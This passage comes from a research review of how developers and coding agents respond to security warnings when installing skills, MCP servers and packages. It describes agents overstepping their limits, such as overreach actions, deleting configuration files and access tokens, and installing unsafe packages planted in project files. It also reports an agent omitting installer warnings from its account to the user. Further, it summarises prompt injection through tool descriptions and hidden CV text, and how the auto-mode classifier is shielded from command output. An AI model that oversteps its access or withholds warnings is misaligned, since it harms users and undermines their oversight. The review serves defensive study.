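The 53 participants averaged almost 16 years of development experience. With the modified library, 50.7% of solutions were secure, compared with 26.9% in the control group. The warning appeared in only 11 tasks, and participants fixed the code in eight of them, which is the source of the study's headline figure of 73%. In the control group, 22 tasks contained similar weak code, and participants fixed one of them unprompted. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, but with only 11 tasks, the true figure behind the 73% could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 90%.

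In three of the eight fixes, participants used the suggested code unchanged. In the other five, they chose a different secure setting, so learning that their first choice was weak may have helped them more than the suggested code did. In the encryption task, everyone who saw the warning correctly judged whether their final code was secure, so the two who kept weak code seem to have known it was weak. In the control group, only 66% of the judgements were correct where the warning would have applied.

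These conditions were much more favorable to a warning than those of a typical skill installer. The warning had no false positives by design, because it appeared only for options that cryptographers consider weak. Even a developer who needed a weak algorithm to work with an old system would have received a correct warning. Because a strong algorithm does the same job as a weak one, developers also lost little by following the advice, and B in the decision rule was close to zero. By contrast, a developer who gives up a flagged skill may lose something useful and may not be avoiding any danger.

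Gorski and colleagues tested only developers' first contact with the warning, so the study can't show whether they would still read it after a month. The participants were unpaid volunteers, recruited mostly through 38,533 emails, and were probably more interested in the subject than most developers. Five other people left the study after seeing a warning. If all five had kept their weak code, the share who fixed it would fall from 73% to 50%, still far above the control group's result. The warning applied to only about half of the insecure solutions because it didn't cover every kind of mistake.

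### What developers want from a warning

In a 2020 follow-up, *Listen to Developers!*, Gorski, Acar and colleagues asked 25 professional developers in four focus groups to design a better console warning. All were men from the Cologne area. Of the 23 who drew a design, all gave it a short title, 20 used colour, 19 included a link to more information, and 17 added a label such as "WARNING". Most also gave the location of the problem in the code, but only six suggested a safer alternative.

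When the developers then looked at the 2018 warning, most found it far too long for a console. They were happier to see that much detail in a code editor or in a report produced after the program was built. Their preference for short console messages makes sense because consoles also display many unrelated messages, and one participant's project produced thousands of warnings.

It is more surprising that so few wanted the warning to suggest an alternative, since the warning with sample code had worked well. When asked to rate the idea, 12 of the 25 were neutral or negative. Some pointed out that the warning can't take into account why a developer chose the weak algorithm, and that a replacement is useless if it breaks compatibility with an existing system. The same objection applies to a registry that recommends another skill with no information about what the first one was for.

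Some participants said they ignore warnings until the program works, then perhaps return to them later. This is risky with an install-time warning, because the installer may never show the warning again. Still, 19 of the 25 participants said they would build such warnings into their own library.

Neither study compared short and long warnings, so it is unclear which works better. A registry that followed the focus groups' advice might print a title and a link, but Chrome users hardly ever opened such a link. A sensible compromise would be to name the specific hazard in the title, for example "Sends commit messages to an outside server", and put the details on the linked page.

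### Warnings on code that developers copy

Developers often copy code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and some of that code is insecure. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) built a modified version of the site that steers people towards secure examples. Choosing between code examples resembles choosing between skills in a registry, because several may do the same job and their security is hard to judge from the page.

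A neural network classified each example as secure or insecure. The modified site put a warning around the insecure ones, with an explanation of the problem beside the relevant line and a list of similar examples classified as secure. If someone copied insecure code anyway, the site blurred the rest of the page and displayed a reminder of the danger. The researchers also designed a search filter that ranked posts with secure code higher.

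In a laboratory study, participants had an hour to complete five programming tasks involving encryption and secure connections, and could use only Stack Overflow for help. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version of the site with or without the warnings and recommendations, and didn't tell them that the study was about security. Participants who saw the warnings and recommendations wrote significantly more secure code, and their programs worked as often as the control group's.

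The recommendations were possible because Fischer and colleagues found a secure alternative that served the same purpose for 6,402 of 6,442 insecure pieces of code, or more than 99%. For about 76%, they found one that was also very similar in structure. A skill registry could perhaps offer substitutes for common jobs such as formatting text or searching the web, but a substitute for a connector to a particular company's database would be harder to find.

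This experiment is consistent with the prediction that developers heed warnings more when a comparable option is easy to find, but it doesn't test the prediction directly. Participants received warnings, recommendations and reminders together, so any one of them could have produced most of the effect. A direct test would give one group warnings alone and another group warnings with alternatives.

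The labels could also be too strict. The experts who trained the network marked every example as either secure or insecure, although they acknowledged that an outdated method can be good enough for some purposes. Recommended examples carried a more cautious message that the system had found no common encryption problems. This wording is more accurate than "secure" and would also suit a skill that has passed a scan.

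### Choosing MCP servers without a warning

In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied how people choose tools for an AI agent. They built a mock registry of 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious, which gave each server's description, source code and configuration instructions. They recruited 20 people through universities, research institutes and personal recommendations. Most worked or studied in software or AI, and 18 had some familiarity with MCP.

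The participants first chose servers for a trip-planning agent, without knowing that any were malicious. They picked an average of 3.15 servers each, and 15 of the 20 (75%) picked at least one malicious server. One participant said they had focused on what the servers could do.

The 75% is about what chance would produce, since someone who picked three of the 13 servers at random would choose at least one malicious server about 71% of the time. The participants' choices also depended on the task. One of the malicious servers claimed to provide weather information, which is useful for planning a trip. Participants also knew that the registry was simulated, so they had less reason to be careful than on their own machines.

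The researchers then told participants that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to find them. Eight people (40%) found none, five found one, four found two, two found three, and one found all four. The average was 1.15, slightly fewer than the 1.23 expected from picking four servers at random. The paper reports only correct identifications, so it is unclear whether people accused the wrong servers or named very few, but in either case, being told that some servers were malicious did little to help them identify which ones.

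Experience in security seems to have helped participants find malicious servers. The six who worked in security found an average of 2.2, compared with 0.7 for the other 14. But one of the six found none, and the groups are too small to estimate the difference among developers in general.

Many participants failed despite trying. Fourteen of the 20 examined source code, looking for signs such as file access, outside connections and code written to be hard to read. These checks make sense for ordinary software, but an MCP server can also influence an agent through the plain-language descriptions of its tools. When the researchers revealed which servers were malicious, nobody could explain how all four worked. Only one person correctly explained the server that starts out harmless and changes after installation.

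In interviews afterwards, nine of the 20 participants said that after their first few uses of MCP tools they had stopped examining warning dialogs, permission requests and the details of operations. Five had got into the habit of turning on automatic approval. Even the one participant who had found all four malicious servers said they checked the first couple of times and then approved everything. These accounts are self-reported and don't separate install-time warnings from runtime approval prompts.

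The study shows that a technical background and access to the source code are often not enough to recognise a malicious server. Its sample of 20 is too small to show how often developers in general install one. Even among people like these participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%, compared with the observed 75%. The study doesn't estimate how much an install-time warning would help, because none of the servers carried one. Fourteen participants said features such as star ratings and verified icons made them more trusting, so a visible label might well have affected their choices, whether or not it was accurate.

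Researchers could test install-time warnings directly by repeating the study and adding real scan results to the pages that only some participants see. They would need to include harmless servers with warnings and malicious servers without them, because otherwise participants could do well by obeying every label.

### When a coding agent does the installing

Three participants used language models to examine the servers' code. The models found some suspicious functions, but one participant reported that the models misclassified malicious instructions as ordinary tool descriptions. Developers also increasingly leave installation to a coding agent, in which case a person might never see the warning.

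Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested agents on a routine request to set up a downloaded project and install the packages it needs. They had altered the project's files so that an agent following them would install something unsafe. In June 2026, they ran seven models in four agent programs, nine combinations in all. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing, because a malicious package can run code during installation. The table combines the results from all nine for the main problems with package names, sources and versions.

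| Problem in the project's files | Agent caught it before installing |
|---|---|
| Plainly misspelled package name | 538 of 540 runs (99.6%) |
| Misspelled name with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 runs (87%) |
| Plausible variant of a real name | 217 of 270 runs (80%) |
| Untrusted source | 127 of 360 runs (35%) |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 runs (0%) |

Agents were much better at spotting misspelled package names than bad download sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models have learned about misspelled packages from the many published security reports about them, whereas companies routinely use additional download sources for legitimate reasons. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

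The average for untrusted sources hides large differences. Claude Opus 4.8 in the agent program Claude Code caught all 40 cases, while GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI caught one. The agent program mattered as well as the model. In one source test, Opus caught the problem in all ten runs in Claude Code but in nine of 30 in Copilot CLI. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in all ten runs in Copilot CLI but in none in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to a pause before Claude Code runs a command, and the second to security instructions in Copilot CLI. These explanations are uncertain because the programs also differ in other ways. A registry that tests its warning with one agent can't assume it will work the same way with another.

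Agents often noticed a problem only after trying to install the package. They flagged the name afterwards in 68 of the 91 runs in which they tried to install a package with a bad name. Opus also mentioned known vulnerabilities after installing the affected version in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. A late warning is more useful for a vulnerability than for a bad name, because a vulnerable package may do no harm until someone exploits it, and the developer can still replace it.

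Bagmar and Saraf had no human comparison group, so these results don't show that agents are more careless than people. They cite Singla and colleagues' analysis of 117,062 dependency changes, in which agents selected a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of their changes, compared with 1.64% for people. The difference is modest, and the agents and people may have worked on different kinds of projects.

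### What happens to a warning that only an agent reads

Bagmar and Saraf tested whether agents pass on install warnings by asking Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable package versions in each of Python, Rust and JavaScript. The Python and Rust installers printed no warnings, and neither model mentioned any vulnerabilities for those packages. JavaScript's npm printed warnings after installing the packages. Opus passed on the warning in all 20 cases, but GPT-5.5 did so in only one.

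An install-time warning can therefore appear in the terminal as intended and never reach the developer. In C-HIP terms, the agent is part of the channel and can lose the message. These npm messages came after installation, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would also have omitted a warning that it had to answer before continuing.

### Asking agents to check, and checking automatically

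Bagmar and Saraf also tried adding security instructions to the request. They gave three OpenAI models a project whose files contained an untrusted source that didn't appear in the installation command. The table shows the share of 15 runs in which the agents caught the untrusted source, and the results for a known vulnerable version under the same instructions.

| Instruction to the agent | Caught untrusted source | Caught vulnerable version |
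|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Detailed rules about trusted sources | 93% | 0% |

In the main experiment, the same models caught the hidden source in nine of 30 runs without any instruction, so the true starting point is probably above zero, though the improvement is still large. But none of these instructions mentioned versions, and the agents kept installing the vulnerable version. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions for known vulnerabilities, it caught the problem in ten of ten runs, compared with two of ten without the instruction.

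So agents can often recognise a danger but don't look for it unless asked. In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it every time when the user asked for a quick security review. Such a review would be more useful before installation, and the request should name everything the agent needs to check.

Instructions that tell agents to be more suspicious may also cause false alarms. The most detailed version told the agent to treat any source other than Python's main registry as potentially dangerous, which would include a company's legitimate private registry. The agents raised no false alarms on a few harmless projects, but those tests used the ordinary setup request without security instructions.

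Bagmar and Saraf wrote a small program that examines each Python package installation command before it runs, whether or not the agent looks for problems itself. The program compares the package's name with those of popular packages, looks up its age, checks the source and configuration, and consults a database of known vulnerabilities. If it finds a problem, it blocks the command and gives the agent the reason.

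The program caught 10 of the 11 scenarios it was designed for, including the vulnerable version that every agent had installed. It missed a real but unrelated package suggested by an error message, because nothing about the package itself looked wrong. All the agents had refused to install that package in every run.

The check also flagged five of the 1,000 most popular Python packages because their names resembled those of other packages. This 0.5% false alarm rate is low, but it covers only the checks on names and sources. The result of ten out of 11 is probably optimistic, since the researchers tested the program on the problems they had built it to find. The program also examines only certain installation commands, and an agent can add packages in other ways.

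### Correcting outdated choices

Even without an attacker, an agent can make a poor choice because its training data is old. In *YUL* (2026), Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus tested a tool that checks the package versions an agent writes into a project. If a newer release exists, the tool blocks the change and gives the version to use instead. It also blocks packages that don't exist.

The researchers gave two coding agents 60 programming tasks, three times with the tool and three times without. Each task required a feature and left the choice of packages to the agent. Without the tool, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). Neither agent declared outdated versions of Python or JavaScript packages, because they normally used commands that look up the latest release, or accepted any newer version. Both used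 outdated versions in all 30 runs involving GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating tasks, where they wrote version numbers from memory.

With the tool, Opus ended up with the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs (93%) in which it had first chosen an outdated one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54 (96%). The message was easy to follow because it contained the exact correction. No group received the same message without a block, so the study can't show how many agents would have followed a warning they were free to ignore.

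In 11 runs, DeepSeek's output suggested that the correction might itself be an attack, mostly because the tool recommended versions released after the model's training data ended. In one run, the output wrongly stated that a real version didn't exist. Opus's output never suggested that the correction was an attack. Claude Code's instructions to the model explain that such messages come from a security hook and should count as coming from the user, whereas DeepSeek's agent program presented them as an unexplained error. Sharma and colleagues think this accounts for the difference, but the two agents also used different models.

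Some outdated choices were deliberate. For example, both agents usually chose an old release of the Kotlin programming language because the project had to run on an old version of Java. Replacing that release automatically could break the program. The newest release can also be dangerous. Bagmar and Saraf describe a 2026 attack in which malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package for connecting to language models, received more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours. An agent required to always use the latest version could install such a release. Sharma and colleagues measured whether versions were current, which is only a rough guide to whether they were safe.

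### Which failures a warning can repair

People and agents can make the same bad choice for different reasons, so a warning that prevents one kind of failure may have no effect on another.

| Failure | Developers | Coding agents | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Nine of 20 MCP participants said they had stopped examining dialogs | Sonnet identified a malicious package only after someone asked for a review | Fewer, more distinctive messages for people; specific instructions or automatic checks for agents |
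| Not knowing | Most MCP participants couldn't find the malicious servers even when they tried | Agents wrote outdated versions from memory | A message that names the problem and a suitable replacement |
| Not believing | Developers doubted that a standard fix would suit their project | DeepSeek suspected that a correct message was an attack | A clear source and evidence that the reader can check |
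| Not passing it on | A developer may install a shared skill without telling colleagues | GPT-5.5 relayed one of 20 npm warnings | Show the finding directly to everyone affected |

The evidence for warnings is strongest in the PyCrypto experiment and the study of outdated versions, where the message supplied a fact the reader lacked and a replacement that usually did the same job. Most skill warnings are less definite. A reader told that a skill "may send data to an outside server" still has to work out whether it does, whether it needs to, and what to use instead. High repair rates for weak encryption or old versions don't show that developers or agents would handle that warning equally well.

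People and agents need different remedies for inattention. People pay less attention to a check the more often they repeat it, but an agent can easily follow a checklist every time. These experiments didn't test whether it would still do so late in a long session. Developers could leave routine checks to the agent or an automatic tool and review only the findings that need a decision.

Agents have a harder time judging which warnings to believe. An agent that distrusts every unexpected message will reject real warnings, but attackers can use fake ones to control an agent that obeys anything labelled "security warning". DeepSeek sometimes solved this problem by checking the recommended versions against the official GitHub records before accepting them. A registry could help by signing its audit results, so that the agent program can verify where a warning came from before the model reads it.

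An agent that interprets a warning correctly and treats it as true may still lack the information to decide whether to continue, because a project's files may not show how much the developer needs the tool or what the agent's credentials could expose. A developer could set a rule in advance, such as allowing flagged skills only in a container without credentials. For cases the rule doesn't cover, the agent program could show the developer the original warning, rather than the model's summary, and wait for an answer.

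## Approval prompts in AI agents: experiments and usage data

An agent program can show a developer a warning, but the developer may not read it. Coding agents already stop for approval many times a day, and researchers have begun to measure how people respond. Most of these runtime approval prompts concern single commands or file edits. They are still relevant to install-time warnings, because many of the people who answer them also add skills and MCP servers, and the command being approved is sometimes itself an installation.

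### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code, ran the largest experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

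The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a classifier based on a language model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the other two cells of the table follow from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
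|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier stopped on its own. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they did little to make up for its mistakes.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the laboratory experiments on habituation. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap, and the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the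 dangerous command even early in a session.

The testers had little to lose, because the machine and the project belonged to the study. The results don't distinguish testers who read a command and didn't care from those who never looked at it. The classifier presumably judged each command as if it were real, so the artificial setting put only the humans at a disadvantage. Developers on their own machines would probably do better than 13.6%, though the experiment can't show how much better.

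It is also unclear how many of the testers were programmers, because the article calls them "professional testers" while its chart caption, as Willison reproduces it on his weblog, calls them "paid developers". Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, which it was about to make the default. It says that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so the feature has commercial value even apart from safety. Testing on clearly dangerous commands may also have improved the classifier's results. An older article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports results on 52 real actions in which an agent went further than an employee wanted. The classifier let 17% of these through, though with so few cases the true figure could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses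 that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The same article describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in the older article. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. But careful users would also have a high approval rate if nearly every command were harmless. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and users refused only those, they would approve 99.9%.

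The 3% refusal rate also doesn't show that users are catching dangerous commands. If ten of 10,000 prompts were dangerous, the same invented rate as before, and users caught 13.6% of those, as the testers did, their 300 refusals would include only one or two dangerous commands. The other 299 or so would be harmless commands, perhaps refused because the agent had misunderstood the task. Telling good judgement from inattention requires a test with known dangers, such as the swapped command.

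The 97% also excludes actions that no longer cause a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

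Anthropic's figures show that many developers treat approval prompts as a nuisance and set rules to avoid them. Such rules can be sensible in a container without credentials, and the figures don't show where the agents ran.

Developers describe similar behavior in surveys. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

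In the survey, 76.6% of the same people said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. They also said they were more willing to grant access in an isolated environment, which is consistent with the decision rule. These are self-reports, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to refuse the kind of commands that respondents said they watch for.

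Developers who carefully review the code their agents write aren't necessarily as careful with approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, the share was 61%, only slightly lower than the 67% among the others.

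Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of this group, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, and some other trait, such as enthusiasm for new tools, may explain both the awareness and the lack of close review. Still, the result doesn't support general reminders that agents can be risky. Developers who made a habit of reading the diff, the line-by-line list of changes an agent has made to the code, did review sensitive actions more closely.

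### Anthropic's switch to automated review

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in new Claude Code sessions for individual subscribers and small teams who had not chosen another setting. Large organisations still had to opt in. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest allow-rules, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

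Besides the experiment, Anthropic cited real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. It had a model grade the harm in each session. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

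This comparison is more realistic than the experiment but less controlled. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems. Flagged sessions may also differ between modes. For example, the safety systems may flag an auto mode session even though the classifier had already prevented the harm. The result fits Anthropic's claim that automated review is safer for typical users, but it doesn't measure how much harm the switch prevented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

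### A notice, a reminder and an alert

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of three kinds of warning on people whose agent had been secretly compromised. The 303 participants each completed three everyday or professional tasks with an agent. In one task, hidden text in a CV led the agent to favour a particular candidate. In another, a tampered guide led it to recommend a malicious Python package. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the risk.

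| Warning | How it appeared | Perceived the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Static notice | Once, at the start of the experiment | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | A small icon and message beside every answer | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | A dialog at suspicious output, which the person had to acknowledge | 25.0% |

The order matches earlier findings about active and passive warnings. Only 24% of people noticed the static notice, which resembles a general disclaimer on a registry's front page. The alert also did poorly. It appeared at the right moment, concerned a real attack and required a click, but in three-quarters of cases people reported nothing unusual. Only 2.7% of people with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert could explain what had happened.

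The paper gives two incompatible sets of group sizes. The method description lists 101 people in the static-notice group, 103 in the reminder group and 99 in the alert group, while the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. Both sets total 303, but only the second fits the paper's reported overall perception rate of 14.1%, since the first would give 17.8%. The percentages also appear to be shares of tasks, not people, because 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived a risk, which is higher than any group's rate.

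Li and colleagues describe the assignment as random and balanced, but the groups had 183, 60 and 60 people. If the researchers recruited some groups at different times, the people in them may have differed in more than the warning they saw. The gap between the static notice and the other two warnings is unlikely to be due to chance, but the warnings may not have caused all of it. The five-point difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance, since each of those groups had only about 60 people. The experiment also had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the static notice had any effect.

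The alert seemed to help most where people could easily check the output. When the agent had written a cover letter with an odd spelling, the share of people who noticed the problem rose from 6.3% with the static notice to 40% with the alert. When the agent had inflated a price in a travel comparison, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. These figures are rough because the alert group had only about 20 people per task. A warning that a skill "may send data to an outside server" is closer to the travel task, because it is hard to check.

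Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack often reported trusting the agent more. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as evidence that the system was protecting them. Registries run the same risk, because a developer who sees three auditors' names on a skill's page may feel protected without acting on what the audits found. Participants in the study by Song and colleagues trusted verified icons in much the same way.

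### Deciding in advance instead of case by case

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested what happens when people decide what an agent may do before it acts, as they do at installation. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the day's tasks required, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the agent tried to buy a lounge pass and read the user's private messages.

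One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and passed the rest to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How people decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved | Overreach blocked |
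|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action separately | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model allowed some actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action separately (plausible range: 8 to 32 points). The gap between the rules and the model was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

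The rules failed mainly because people set most of them (114 of 140) to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were prompted about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. In the private information category, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without interfering with the day's tasks, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

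People with rules approved more at runtime, which is harder to explain. Those most opposed to an action may have set "never" and so received no prompt, leaving more permissive people to answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because even counting the blocked actions, 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided everything separately. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment didn't test this, and people in all three groups felt similarly in control.

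The result is limited because no real money or data was at stake and some of the overreach was mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of people approved when they decided case by case. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, because too few people in that group had finished. The gap was 20 points with the added participants and 25 without them, so they didn't create it, but the original group had only 16 people.

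The experiment suggests that installing a flagged skill and relying on the agent to request approval before each command is a weak compromise, because the developer may approve most of the requests. It doesn't show that a firm decision at installation is worse than a later prompt. The 16 "never" rules blocked everything they covered, including 11 actions that the tasks required.

### Prompts that show consequences

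Some approval prompts don't contain enough information for even an attentive person to judge the action. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. They judged that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; a few involved both. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the script contains.

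In one of the reported accidents, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with the configurations and access tokens for every server. Auditing the new server couldn't have revealed this risk, because it came from the agent.

Public reports can't show how often prompts work, since people seldom report an accident that a prompt prevented. These reports also come from users who noticed the damage or researchers demonstrating a weakness. Zhong and colleagues found causes in the models and agent programs more often than in user review, so better prompts would address only part of the problem.

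Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed a prompt that describes the combined effect of an action and the steps before it. In their example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and asks to send it to the auditor. An ordinary prompt doesn't reveal the problem, because the recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless. The new prompt repeats the user's restriction, states that the file contains raw invoice rows, and links to the steps that show this.

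The researchers gave 80 unpaid volunteers one of four interfaces, 20 people each. Everyone made 12 decisions, of which half concerned unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
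| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The consequence view added no information beyond what was in the log, and its extra benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

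Half of the requests participants saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. In real use, almost all requests are harmless. If the rates in the table held when one request in 1,000 was unsafe, replacing the short description with the consequence view would stop about 190 more harmless requests for each additional unsafe one. People would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds once they had seen hundreds of harmless ones, but measuring the resulting tradeoff would take a study in which unsafe requests are rare.

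The idea suits installation well because a message from the coding tool, unlike a registry's label, could reflect the agent's configuration: "This skill sends text to an outside server. Your agent can read the production database key." Neither fact is alarming alone, and a developer might otherwise see them weeks apart. The developer can also see from the second sentence that removing the key is an alternative to cancelling the installation.

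### From runtime prompts to installation

Anthropic's usage data contain one hint that people take less frequent questions more seriously. Claude Code can write a plan and ask for approval before starting work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. Plans appear less often than commands and cover more of the work, as do install-time warnings. If rarity and scope explain the difference, developers might treat a warning about a new skill more like a plan than like another shell command.

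But people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% chose a misunderstood task or wrong direction, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% changes beyond what they had requested. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. The question wasn't specifically about plans, but misunderstandings first become visible in a plan. Many of the 39% are probably corrections rather than refusals of something dangerous.

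Rejecting a plan also takes little effort, since the developer just types what is wrong and the agent writes a better one. A developer who rejects a skill has to find another or do without. Plans are also easy to judge because the developer knows what the task was, whereas evaluating a skill's audit result means judging somebody else's code.

An installer could gain some of these advantages by letting the developer request a change instead of answering yes or no. "Install it, but without network access" is closer to correcting a plan than to cancelling it. Salerno and colleagues make a related recommendation for runtime prompts, that tools should distinguish refusing one action from refusing the whole approach. No one has tested whether developers would reply to an installer this way.

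Making warnings rare is unlikely to be enough to get developers to heed them. Testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, which is the best available hint of what people do before many prompts have worn them down. Those testers may have brought habits from earlier work, and they were responding to prompts in a coding session rather than on a registry page. But the figure is consistent with the results for the fake Silverlight dialog.

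When an agent does the installing, install-time warnings can be compared directly with runtime prompts, because the developer sees the installation as one more command to approve. In auto mode, the developer may not see it. The default rules for auto mode's classifier prohibit an agent from running code copied from outside repositories, which might stop some skill installations. They also allow the agent to install packages already listed in the project's own files, which is where Bagmar and Saraf planted unsafe packages in their tests.

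An install-time warning, such as a "Fail" audit result printed in the terminal, would also reach the agent but not the classifier reviewing its actions, because the warning is command output. Anthropic says the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not command output, so that attackers can't use that output to influence it. The company has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, but the additions it lists don't include messages from installers.

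## How accurate the scanners are and whether their badges deserve trust

The accuracy of audit results determines whether an agent program should show them to a developer or act on them without asking. In mid-2026 the operators of ClawHub published scan results for nearly every skill on the site. Other researchers have since tested the scanners on skills whose safety was already known.

### What the ClawHub data contain

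*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes 67,453 skills, each in its latest public version as of May 31, 2026. Three scanners examined almost all of them. VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus engines, which mostly look for known malware. ClawHub's static analysis searches text and code for dangerous patterns, such as commands that delete files. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive access and behaviour that doesn't match a skill's description.

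A language model (GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of the skills) then uses all three results, along with each skill's origin and moderation history, to give a final verdict. It classified 61.9% of the skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious.

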